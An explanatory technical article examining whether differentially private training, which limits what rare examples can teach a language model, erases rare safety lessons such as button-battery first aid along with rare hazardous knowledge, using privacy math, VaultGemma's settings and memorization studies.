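# Does training noise that erases rare examples also erase rare safety behaviors?

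## How private training limits what one example can teach

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record from a dataset only slightly changes the probability of any result computed from it. Developers use it to train machine-learning models on texts, images or medical files without revealing whether any particular item was in the training data. The usual method limits how far each training example can move the model, then adds random noise to hide what remains of that example's effect. As a side effect, the model tends to miss lessons that only a few examples teach, though it still learns those that many examples teach.

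That could be good or bad for safety. Suppose a language model's training data contains two rare lessons, each in exactly three documents. One is hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a technical detail that gets a would-be attacker past a known obstacle. The other is the right response to an unusual emergency. If a child over the age of one swallows a button battery, Cleveland Clinic advises giving honey on the way to the hospital because it can reduce the damage to the esophagus. A developer would want the noise to erase the first lesson and spare the second.

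No step of the method uses the meaning of the documents, so the noise cannot use meaning to preserve a rare safety lesson while erasing another rare example. The model may still learn one better than the other, depending on how much the rest of the training data supports each. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with this noise and then measured how its safety behavior varies with the rarity of each situation in training, so much of the answer has to come from the mathematics and from experiments on related questions.

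### The guarantee

The formal definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that match except for a single record, which only one of them contains. Call the training procedure M. It involves chance, so two runs on the same data give two different models, and one can speak of the probability that a run ends in a model with some property S. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard condition, which must hold for every such pair and every S:

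Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities to e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 7.4 when ε is 2, and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. Abadi and colleagues describe it as the chance that the plain ε guarantee fails, and prefer a value below one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee, but when both are 0 the result is useless because it does not depend on the data at all. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practitioners' guide, reports that analysts typically pick an ε below 1 for simple statistics such as an average, and relax this to 10 or less for deep learning.

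Now let S be "the model gives the honey advice correctly". Suppose a single record teaches that advice, and that 1% of training runs without the record would produce a model that gets it right. At ε = 2 and a negligible δ, including the record can raise that figure to at most 7.4%. The arithmetic is the same if S is "the model states the hazardous detail correctly". At ε = 8 the limit rises above 100%, so the inequality no longer rules out learning from one record, and experiments are needed to find out whether the model does.

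The starting figure of 1% matters as much as ε. If the model already reaches the right answer in nine runs out of ten because of other records, the extra record can add little, and losing it does little harm.

DP was designed to limit only what follows from one person's participation in a dataset. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011), by DP co-inventor Cynthia Dwork, gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They rise whether or not Mary took part, because the finding rests on many people's records. The study also helps Mary, who goes on to join a program to quit. DP does not prevent such findings, and Dwork notes that its limit on the effects of one person's participation covers "harm (or good, for that matter)". In the same way, DP does not prevent a model from learning a hazardous fact that thousands of web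 pages repeat.

### One training step in numbers

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm picks a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that shows how the error on that example would change if the parameters changed. The algorithm averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the error. DP-SGD, the private version that Abadi and colleagues adapted to deep networks, also shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed clipping bound and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the sum of the gradients.

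An invented case with two parameters, three examples and a clipping bound of 1 is enough to show the effect.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a common lesson | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| B, the same common lesson | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| C, a rare lesson | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (4.4, 4) | | (2.0, 0.8) |

Clipping leaves A and B unchanged. It divides C by 5, which keeps its direction and cuts its length to 1. Training then adds random noise to each of the two numbers in the summed vector. The noise's standard deviation is the clipping bound times a setting called the noise multiplier, so a multiplier of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1 here. If the noise is (0.3, −1.1), the noisy sum is (2.3, −0.3), and dividing by three gives the vector for the update, roughly (0.77, −0.10).

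Only C pushed on the second parameter, and the noise reversed its push. This happens about one time in five. For the first parameter, where all three examples push the same way, the noise reverses their combined push about one time in forty.

Removing C would change the clipped sum by a vector of length exactly 1, and no example can change it by more. This limit makes the privacy guarantee possible, because the developer can scale the noise to it without looking at the data. Clipping depends only on the length of an example's gradient. That length has some connection with rarity, since *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found longer gradients and larger accuracy losses in small groups. But it has no evident connection with danger.

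A full training run repeats the step many times, and each repetition weakens the privacy guarantee. An accounting procedure computes the final ε from the noise multiplier, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million records, batches of 5,000, a noise multiplier of 1 and a δ of one in a million. They report an ε of 0.59 after one pass through the data and 4.62 after a hundred.

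The same arithmetic applies to language models at a very different scale. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained privately from the start, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Along the direction of any one gradient, the noise therefore has a standard deviation smaller than the clipping bound, so a single step would hide a sequence rather poorly from an observer who knew it was in the batch. But if the training set held its full 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), each sequence entered only about four of the 100,000 batches, and new noise was added for every batch.

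### Clipping the whole batch gives no such limit

Many developers who aren't concerned with privacy also clip gradients to keep training stable. Abadi and colleagues note that clipping after averaging is usually enough for this purpose. But clipping in that order removes the separate limit on each example's contribution, and the difference is easy to miss in a configuration file.

With the numbers above, the plain average of the three gradients is (1.47, 1.33), with a length of 1.98. Clipping that average to length 1 gives (0.74, 0.67). Without C, the average would be (0.7, 0), which is too short to be clipped, so the change to the second parameter comes entirely from C. If C were a hundred times longer, at (300, 400), the clipped average would be (0.60, 0.80), which is almost exactly C's direction, and A and B would have almost no effect on the update. Under per-example clipping, the longer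 C would still contribute (0.6, 0.8) to the sum, the same as the original C.

A line such as "gradient clipping: 1.0" in a description of ordinary training therefore doesn't show that the run suppressed learning from rare examples. The run may even have let a rare, surprising example dominate a step. Some software clips the averages of small groups of examples instead of clipping each example. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this preserves the privacy guarantee but adds more noise.

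### What counts as one example

The definition refers to one record but doesn't specify what counts as a record. The developer chooses, and that choice is called the privacy unit. The *event-level privacy* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a small unit, where two databases are neighbors if they differ in one event, such as a single transaction. A larger unit includes everything one user contributed.

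VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The software that builds the sequences may also draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. A hazardous detail on one web page could therefore enter training as seven records, each allowed its own limited influence on the model. Ponomareva and colleagues say that repetition "dilutes" the protection, and a rule called group privacy describes how fast it weakens.

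A small privacy unit, such as a single example, gives little protection for text that people type. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) observe that one user may supply many thousands of examples and type the same sensitive phrase several times. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the example of a bank account number that recurs across one person's records. McMahan and colleagues' remedy, DP-FedAvg, comes from federated learning, in which the data stays on users' devices. Each selected device trains the current model on its own data and computes the total change to the model. The algorithm clips each user's total change to a fixed maximum length, adds up the clipped changes, and adds noise to the sum. *DP-LAC* (2026) still describes DP-FedAvg as the de facto algorithm for private federated learning.

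Private training can work well on average. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model with noise on data from 763,430 users. At an ε of 4.6, it matched the 17.5% accuracy of a model trained without noise, but took roughly sixty times the computation. But most correct predictions are of common words, so overall accuracy could stay level while accuracy on rare words fell.

The privacy unit affects how a team should count its safety examples. Suppose one specialist writes fifty dialogues about swallowed batteries. If each dialogue is a unit, together they can have up to fifty times as much influence on the model as one dialogue could. If the unit is the contributor instead, the algorithm clips all fifty together, so their combined influence can be no greater than the most one dialogue could have. This follows from the definition of the unit and needs no experiment.

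The support count of a fact or behavior is the number of independent training records that teach it. A fact with a support count of one is a singleton. Copies complicate the count because seven copies of a page contribute to training seven times but give the model only one wording to learn from.

### The long tail and memorization

Low support counts are common because data about the world tends to have a long tail, with many kinds of example that each occur rarely but together make up a sizable share of the whole. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives the example of bird pictures, which show many species from various angles and in various surroundings. Many of these combinations hardly ever appear. Feldman also considers an idealized case with 50,000 kinds of item, where the second most frequent kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common,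 and so on. In a sample of 50,000 items, about 17% are the only one of their kind.

What a model does with a singleton is often memorization. In everyday use the word suggests reciting a text verbatim. Feldman's definition is broader, and compares two probabilities:

memorization of an example = Pr[correct on it, when it was in the training data] − Pr[correct on it, when it was not]

If a model gets an example right in 95% of training runs that include it and 5% of runs that leave it out, the example's memorization score is 0.9, the difference between the two rates. The score would be 0 if the model got it right 95% of the time either way, because it could learn to predict the answer from other records. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorized when its score is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

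DP directly caps the memorization score. If p is the probability of a correct answer without the example, DP limits the probability with the example to e^ε × p + δ. Subtracting p gives a memorization score of at most (e^ε − 1) × p + δ. For ε = 2 and p = 1%, that is about 0.064, far below 0.5. Feldman states a simpler cap, e^ε − 1 + δ, which does not depend on p, but it exceeds 1 once ε passes about 0.7 and then no longer limits the score. The version with p shows that the cap is tightest for answers the model would almost never get right without the example.

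*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that image classifiers memorize outliers and mislabeled examples, but also examples that markedly improve accuracy on similar new images. Feldman argues that a learning algorithm cannot keep only the useful examples, because one sample is not enough to determine whether it comes from a kind of case that will recur or is an outlier that won't. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, likewise describes mislabeled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training.

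These arguments concern useful and useless examples. Applying them to safe and hazardous ones is an inference, though a fairly secure one, because a document's frequency doesn't indicate whether it is hazardous. A person or a filter can often recognize a hazardous document by reading it.

### Three kinds of safety behavior

A rare safety behavior is the right response to a dangerous or delicate situation that few training examples show. Parts of that response may still be common, as with a swallowed button battery. According to the National Capital Poison Center's *Swallowed a Button Battery?*, more than 3,500 people in the United States swallow one each year, which is few compared with the emergencies that fill most first-aid texts.

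Part of the right response is to treat this as an emergency and get the child to a hospital at once. This general advice also applies to poisonings, head injuries and chest pain, so its support count includes examples of all of them. That count may be in the thousands even if only three documents mention batteries. A model that learned nothing from those three documents would probably still give this advice.

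Another part, giving honey, is an exception to the common caution against letting a patient eat or drink before a procedure under anesthesia. A model that had kept the caution and lost the exception would tell the parents to give nothing. Exceptions look more fragile than general patterns, because the few examples of an exception have to overcome both the noise and the pull of the many ordinary examples. This exception also doesn't apply to infants. Cleveland Clinic warns that honey is extremely dangerous for children under one, and that an infant who has swallowed a battery should have nothing to eat or drink. A model that kept the exception but lost this limit would be worse than one that lost both.

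The remaining part depends on knowing a rare fact. *Foreign Body Ingestion in Children*, a 2026 medical review, gives the dose of honey as 10 milliliters every ten minutes, within 12 hours of swallowing the battery, for a child of at least 12 months who is stable and can swallow safely. It adds that giving honey must not delay removal of the battery. General good sense about emergencies would not produce those figures. Much of the older literature cannot supply them either, since the National Capital Poison Center added the advice on honey to its guideline only in June 2018, according to its *Battery Ingestion Triage and Treatment Guideline* (2019).

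This last kind of behavior most resembles the hazardous detail. Both are specific and hard to infer from anything else, and in the example both have a support count of three. If their gradients are of similar length and the rest of the data doesn't help the model learn either one, noise strong enough to keep the model from learning the hazardous detail will probably also keep it from learning the honey dose.

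## Estimating how many examples a lesson needs

Noise that erases a lesson taught by three documents would probably not erase one taught by three thousand. A developer can use two short calculations to estimate where between these numbers learning becomes possible. The first extends the privacy guarantee from a single example to several, which gives an upper limit on how much the model can learn from them. The second compares the effect of a group of examples on the model with the noise that accumulates over the whole run. For VaultGemma, the upper limit stops being useful at four training sequences, while the comparison with noise suggests that an isolated lesson needs about 48.

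### A ceiling from the privacy guarantee

To extend the guarantee from one record to k records, imagine adding the records one at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. After k additions the multiplier is at most e^(kε). The δ allowances also build up, because each new step multiplies the earlier ones. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, quotes the standard form of this rule, known as group privacy. If training satisfies DP with ε and δ for single examples, then for groups of k examples it satisfies DP with

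ε for the group = k × ε

δ for the group = k × e^(kε) × δ

Suppose that 0.1% of training runs would produce a model that gives the honey dose correctly without having seen any document about it. Take ε = 2 and ignore δ for now. Each document can multiply that figure by at most e², or about 7.4, so one document can raise it to at most 0.74%, two to 5.5%, and three to 40%. With four, the multiplication gives nearly 300%, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. Applying the same inequality to wrong answers gives a limit of 99.97% for four documents.

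The ceiling reaches 100% when the number of examples, k, equals ln(1/p) divided by ε, where p is the starting probability. For p = 0.1%, the logarithm is 6.9, so the ceiling stays below 100% through 13 examples at ε = 0.5 but reaches it with the first example at ε = 8. For a detail that a model would produce by chance once in a million runs, the logarithm is 13.8, so at ε = 2 the ceiling stays below 100% through six examples instead of three. The ceiling is most useful for exact details that nobody could guess, and least useful for details the model is already fairly likely to produce.

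The growth of δ can end the protection sooner. VaultGemma's δ is so small that the group allowance for three sequences is only about one in 7.5 million. The allowance reaches 53% at ten sequences and passes 100% at eleven, where the rule gives no limit even for an outcome that was almost impossible before the sequences were added. With the same ε and a δ of one in a million, the allowance passes 100% at seven sequences.

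Part of this weakness arises because the rule applies to any private procedure and uses only the final ε and δ, ignoring how DP-SGD works. Ganesh instead computes the group's guarantee from how many of its examples are likely to fall into the same batch. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) likewise replaces the general rule with a direct analysis of the sampling. The direct method also avoids a numerical problem. For one run of 2,000 steps, Ganesh found that a standard calculator in Google's TensorFlow Privacy software returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. But for a fixed δ, the true ε for a group of k examples is still at least k times the ε for one example. Better accounting therefore mostly fixes the growth of δ and leaves the figures of 0.74%, 5.5% and 40% unchanged.

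A ceiling of 40% means that the model will learn the dose from three documents in at most 40% of runs. The actual rate could be zero, since a procedure that ignored its training data entirely would satisfy the same guarantee. A low ceiling is therefore evidence that the model is unlikely to have learned a hazardous detail from those documents, but a high ceiling only means that the guarantee doesn't rule out learning a safety lesson.

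### The signal against the accumulated noise

The second calculation compares the strength of the lesson's push with that of the noise under the conditions most favorable to the lesson: k examples teach it, their gradients all point in the same direction throughout training, and each gradient has the maximum length that clipping allows, C.

Call q the sampling rate, which is the probability that a given example enters a given batch. Over T steps an example enters about q × T batches, and each time it pushes by C. Together the k examples push by

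signal = k × q × T × C

Training also adds noise at every step. Along any one direction its standard deviation is s × C, where s is the noise multiplier. The noise at each step is independent of the noise at the others, so much of it cancels. The variances add up to T × s² × C², and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that:

noise = √T × s × C

Dividing the first by the second gives

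signal-to-noise ratio = q × k × √T / s

The clipping bound cancels because it scales both the signal and the noise. A constant learning rate also cancels. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) derive this ratio in *TAN Without a Burn* for a single example in a one-parameter model. Their definition also divides by √2, which is a matter of convention.

VaultGemma's published settings provide an example. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. With an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, q is about 0.0000408, so each sequence enters about 4.08 of the 100,000 batches and its total push is 4.08 clipping bounds. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of √100,000 × 0.614, or about 194 clipping bounds. A single sequence has a ratio of 4.08 / 194, or about 0.021, so reaching a ratio of one takes about 48 sequences.

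At a ratio of one, the noise would still reverse the lesson's combined push in about 16% of runs. The table shows this estimate next to the ceiling, again for ε = 2 and a starting probability of 0.1%.

| Sequences that teach the lesson | Highest probability under the guarantee | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance that noise reverses the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.74% | 0.02 | 49% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0.04 | 48% |
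| 3 | 40% | 0.06 | 47% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.08 | 47% |
| 48 | 100% | 1.0 | 16% |
| 96 | 100% | 2.0 | 2% |

With three sequences, the direction of the total push is close to a coin toss, even though the guarantee would allow the model to learn the lesson in 40% of runs.

The figure of 48 depends on several assumptions. Google has not published the exact number of sequences, so 12.7 billion is inferred from the token count. If there were twice as many, q would halve and the answer would be 95. Copies of the same document also count toward the 48. Seven documents that each entered the data the maximum of seven times would supply 49 sequences, although *VaultGemma* reports fewer than three draws per document for most sources.

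The assumption about direction is the most generous one. A sequence that mentions the honey dose also contains grammar, names and other facts, and its gradient reflects all of them. If only a tenth of the clipped gradient points toward the lesson, the number of examples needed rises from 48 to about 476. Gradients from different documents may also point in somewhat different directions because the documents word the lesson differently. The gradient also shrinks as the model begins to get the answer right.

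The formula also gives every step equal weight, but in practice the learning rate changes during training, and later updates can partly undo earlier ones. Unequal weights can only lower the ratio, because equal weights let the noise cancel most effectively. So 48 is a best case for a lesson that gets no help from the rest of the data. Reaching 48 also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a push in the right direction may be too small to change the answer. Experiments that repeat a fact a known number of times are a better guide to how many examples a correct answer requires.

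### Why the two answers differ

The two calculations give very different results, 4 and 48, for the same training run, even though they assume much the same kind of lesson. Ganesh shows that the direct group calculation is exact when the k examples always push at full strength in one direction and no other example pushes at all. The signal-to-noise estimate assumes the same favorable case. But the direct group calculation is exact only for an observer who sees the model after every step.

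Such an observer has a large advantage because VaultGemma's noise hides a sequence poorly on the few steps when that sequence is in the batch. Someone using the finished model sees only the total, in which the sequence's roughly four pushes are mixed with noise from 100,000 steps.

Sander and colleagues found that this difference becomes large when the noise multiplier is below about 2, where ε rises steeply even if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Above 2, ε depends almost entirely on that ratio, and a short formula approximates it well. With VaultGemma's settings, the short formula gives an ε of about 0.14, while the real accounting gives 2. If ε were 0.14, the ceiling for an outcome with a starting probability of 0.1% would hold until about 49 sequences instead of four. The close match with 48 is a coincidence, because it depends on the choice of 0.1%, but most of the gap comes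 from the low noise multiplier.

This makes ε a poor measure of how much rare knowledge a training run removes. If Google had made both the batch and the noise multiplier four times as large, their ratio would be the same, and an isolated lesson would still need about 48 sequences. But the multiplier would be about 2.5, and ε should fall to about 0.14. The smaller ε would support a much stronger proof that the model lacks a rare hazardous detail, even though the noise would have removed no more of that detail.

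That prediction is an inference, but experiments on image classifiers give it some support. Sander and colleagues changed the batch size and noise multiplier together, keeping their ratio at each step constant. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes, it declined gradually as the batches grew. Both results are for overall accuracy, so accuracy on rare images may have followed a different pattern.

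### Why a shared lesson needs fewer examples of its own

Both calculations so far treat the lesson as isolated. That assumption is easy to drop in the signal-to-noise formula by replacing k with the sum of scores for every example in the training set. Each score measures how far the example's clipped gradient pushes in the lesson's direction, where 1 is a full push, 0 is no push, and a negative score is a push in the opposite direction.

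Three documents about batteries contribute a score of 3 to the advice to take a child who has swallowed one to a hospital at once. At VaultGemma's settings, that gives a ratio of 0.06. If 10,000 sequences about other emergencies each pushed 1% as far in the same direction, they would add 100 to the score and raise the ratio to about 2.2. Those sequences would not raise the score for the honey dose.

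When a lesson is an exception to a general rule, the common examples can have negative scores. If the same 10,000 sequences each pushed 1% against the advice to give honey, three documents in favor would hardly affect the total. Ordinary training can often teach the model an exception anyway, because the gradients from the common cases shrink as the model fits them, while the few examples of the exception keep pushing until the model separates the two. With noise, that late, weak push may never be enough for the model to learn the exception.

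These scores are invented, and the conclusion is an inference from the formula. The conclusion applies to hazardous knowledge as much as to safety lessons, because texts on ordinary chemistry would reinforce a dangerous detail that resembles it. It may also apply to refusals of rare dangerous requests, if they share a gradient with refusals of common ones.

The closest published support comes from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. They analyze a small two-layer network that classifies images. In their model, each image consists of a feature shared by all images of its class and a pattern of its own. The network can classify a new image by the shared feature or, if that feature is weak, by the image's resemblance to patterns the network has memorized.

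For each route, they derive an upper limit on the error after DP-SGD. With everything else fixed, the term for learning from the shared feature grows in proportion to the number of images in the class. The term for memorized patterns grows only with the square root of that number, and privacy noise usually weakens it more. Four times as many images would therefore quadruple the first term but only double the second. Because these are upper limits, comparing them suggests which route is more fragile but doesn't prove how large the difference is in a real model.

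Experiments by Zhang and colleagues agree with the theory. On artificial data at ε = 8, a network trained without privacy learned the shared features and the individual patterns about equally strongly. A network trained with DP-SGD aligned far less with the individual patterns than with the shared features, but it still reached nearly the best possible accuracy when the shared feature was strong enough. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained with privacy were clearly less accurate on atypical images than on typical ones, while those trained without it were about equally accurate on both.

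Atypical images were identified by how much each one adds to the statistical spread of its class, without counting similar images in the training set. The results support the idea that shared lessons survive better, but without those counts they can't show how many examples an isolated lesson needs.

### What it costs to miss lessons taught once

Both calculations suggest that an isolated singleton is mostly lost at VaultGemma's settings. How much this matters depends on how often similar cases come up later. Feldman developed a theory of this question and concluded that a model must memorize singletons to approach the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data.

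Suppose a training set has n examples, and one kind of case appears in it once. If that kind makes up about one in n of all cases, learning it improves accuracy by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, learning it barely improves accuracy. A learner can't tell from one appearance which is true, so if it skips every kind it has seen only once, it also loses the useful ones.

The loss from missing the kinds of example that appear only once depends on their average frequency. In Feldman's idealized case, where about 8,500 of the 50,000 examples are such singletons, this average is about 0.47/50,000. A model that learned none of them would encounter a kind it had missed in about 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or 8%, of cases. With ten possible labels, a tenth of its guesses would be right by luck, so the added error is about 7 percentage points. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%, so missing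 the singletons raises it by nearly half.

The argument requires that many kinds have a frequency near 1/n, and that the model can't work out the answer from the rest of the data. Feldman proves that ignoring singletons adds almost no error if kinds are either much more common or much rarer than 1/n. The second condition holds for the honey dose but not for general emergency advice.

The theory also predicts that some groups lose more accuracy than others. Feldman considers a learner whose memorization score can't exceed 0.5. With ten labels, this limit reduces accuracy as much as an ε of about 1.8 would. It adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 5,000 kinds of case and 50,000 examples, and about 3.5 points for a group with the same variety but only 10,000 examples. The smaller group loses more because more of its kinds of case appear only once or a few times.

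Accuracy gives every future case the same weight, which is a problem for safety. A kind of case that makes up one in 50,000 questions can change accuracy by at most 0.002 percentage points, whether it concerns an unusual bird or a child who has swallowed a battery. The theory explains why rare cases matter collectively, but a developer would have to judge separately how much harm each wrong answer could do.

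### Testing the theory on images and text

Feldman and the Google researcher Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the images, because measuring every image's effect directly would have required retraining the model without each one in turn. They then estimated each image's memorization score by comparing the models trained on it with the models trained without it. The same comparison showed how much the models' performance on a test image depended on a particular training image.

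About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but if the memorized images were mostly useless outliers, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

The more direct evidence comes from pairs in which a memorized training image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The researchers found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image.

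They then removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of that drop came from the 888 test images that depended on the removed images, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. A developer who watched only overall accuracy might have accepted the 2.5-point drop.

The pairs with an influence above 0.4 are less interesting, because nearly all of them were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series that had been split between the training and test sets during data collection. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar scenes from different sources. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many similar examples of each, had only 35 pairs, as the theory would predict for data with little variety.

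Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran a related test on three text tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. To save computation, they approximated memorization mathematically instead of retraining thousands of models. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones.

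The memorized reviews were often exceptions, such as negative reviews that begin with praise. Positive phrases averaged 35.8% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, compared with 23.2% in negative reviews overall. This fits the idea that exceptions to a common pattern rely on memorization. But Zheng and Jiang used classification tasks and started from a language model already trained on a lot of English, so the result may not carry over to facts that a model has to learn from scratch and then write out.

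None of these experiments on images or text used private training. They show what a model loses when certain examples are missing. DP-SGD keeps those examples but weakens their effect, so it could cause smaller losses than removing them would. Unlike removal, it also weakens the effect of all the other examples.

### When an answer needs several rare facts

Feldman's theory concerns new cases that resemble one training example, but many real questions combine several things that a model learned separately. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorized singletons can also help with such questions, even if the combination never occurred in training.

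Their proof concerns a linear model, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer. Most training examples contain several common features and at most one rare one. The model can learn the common amounts from many examples and then subtract them to find the rare feature's amount, as a shopper can work out one unknown price from a receipt's total and the other prices. If the data has no errors, one example of the rare feature is enough. The model can then add the amounts for two rare features it has never seen in the same example.

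They also tried this with neural networks. Each training example contained three images of handwritten characters, and the network had to predict the sum of their values. Most characters were ordinary digits, but ten were unfamiliar symbols, each of which had an assigned value from 0 to 9 and appeared exactly once in the training set. The test examples contained two of these symbols together, which no training example did.

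A network that read each of the three images separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it could memorize the symbols. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small, prevented memorization and raised the test loss to 2.87. The training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, so the damage was much easier to see on new combinations than on the training data. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer on had a test loss of about 23 in both conditions, so memorizing the symbols helped it little.

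The networks were small, and weight decay differs from the clipping and noise of DP-SGD. Zhou and colleagues also point out that memorization can make combinations worse if a rare example has the wrong label or a misleading association. But the result suggests that losing a singleton can also affect questions that don't closely resemble it.

To answer a parent whose ten-month-old may have swallowed a battery, a model needs to know both that honey can help and that infants must not have it. Suppose that each of these rare facts independently survives the noise in 40% of training runs. Then only 16% of runs would produce a model that knows both, and 48% would produce a model that knows exactly one. Half of the models that know only one would know that honey can help but not that infants must not have it. An attacker whose plan depends on several rare details faces the same problem, since each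 additional detail lowers the chance that the model has kept them all.

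## Telling apart the effects of clipping, noise and group size

The signal-to-noise estimate depends mainly on a lesson's support count, but a group's size doesn't fully determine how much private training harms it. In experiments on classifiers, which sort images, texts or personal records into categories, small groups usually lose the most accuracy, though some lose almost none and some large groups lose more than small ones.

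In this research, disparate impact means a larger loss of accuracy in some groups or classes than in others. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from clipping, noise or group size, and the answer affects which rare lessons a developer should expect a model to lose.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first showed the effect by training models with and without privacy. Three of their tasks compared common and rare groups directly.

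| Task | Common group | Rare group | ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender from a photograph | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | target below 10 |
| Positive or negative tweet | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 |
| Type of plant or animal | 20,574 birds (largest class) | 1,119 ray-finned fish (smallest class) | 4.67 |

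In all three, private training generally reduced accuracy more for the rare groups. The privately trained species model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on the large classes but much less accurate on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both models recognized them well even though they were fairly rare in the data. In another test, on 60,000 faces, private training tended to reduce accuracy most for the groups on which the ordinary model was already least accurate.

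In the tweet experiment, the researchers made the task easier by adding an emoji to 90% of the tweets, chosen according to each tweet's tone and dialect. A model could therefore get most answers right by learning what four emoji meant. The private models did this almost perfectly for the common dialect but much less well for the rare one, where each emoji appeared about 450 times, so even a very easy pattern can be learned poorly if it is rare enough.

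The fourth task was next-word prediction for 80,000 Reddit users. The private and ordinary models were both right about 18% of the time, but the private model used fewer different words. It was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and more accurate for users with very small vocabularies. Many of the users with very small vocabularies wrote mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that was easy to predict.

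The privacy guarantee in that task was very weak. The researchers' formula gives a noise multiplier of only about 0.01 for their settings. Clipping is therefore more likely than noise to have caused the difference, although they did not test this.

### Making one digit rare

To look for causes, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They kept only 500 of the 5,851 training images of "8" and about 6,000 of each other digit. They trained a small network for 60 passes through the data, with batches of 256, a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, which gave an ε of 6.23. They also trained the network with clipping alone and with noise alone.

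| Training | Accuracy on "8" |
| --- | --- |
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Both | 77% |

Clipping and noise each reduced accuracy on "8" by 4 percentage points on their own but by 20 points together, so most of the drop came from combining them. With both, accuracy on "2", a common digit that the model rarely confused with "8", fell only from 99% to 98%.

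The gradient lengths suggest why. With noise alone, the average gradient for "8" was long enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping alone, the shortened gradients could still improve parts of the network that the other digits didn't affect. With both, the average gradient for "8" reached a length of 170 and was still 110 at the end, because the network kept getting these images wrong. Clipping cut such gradients to a length of 1, and because a typical batch contained only two or three images of "8", the noise then hid much of what remained.

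Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. With only 50 images of "8", a model trained privately at an ε below 10 failed to learn the digit.

That failure is a useful check on the signal-to-noise formula. At these settings, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.66 for one image and 33 for 50, so under its favorable assumptions, two images would be enough to teach an isolated lesson. But people write an "8" in many ways, and the gradients of different images don't all point in the same direction. The network also has to separate "8" from similar digits that are much more common. The estimate of 48 sequences for VaultGemma could be far too low for a lesson with this much variety.

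Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov picked "8" as the rare class because the ordinary model missed it more often than any other digit, usually by confusing it with "3" or "9". The rare class was therefore also the hardest, so the main comparison with "2" can't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

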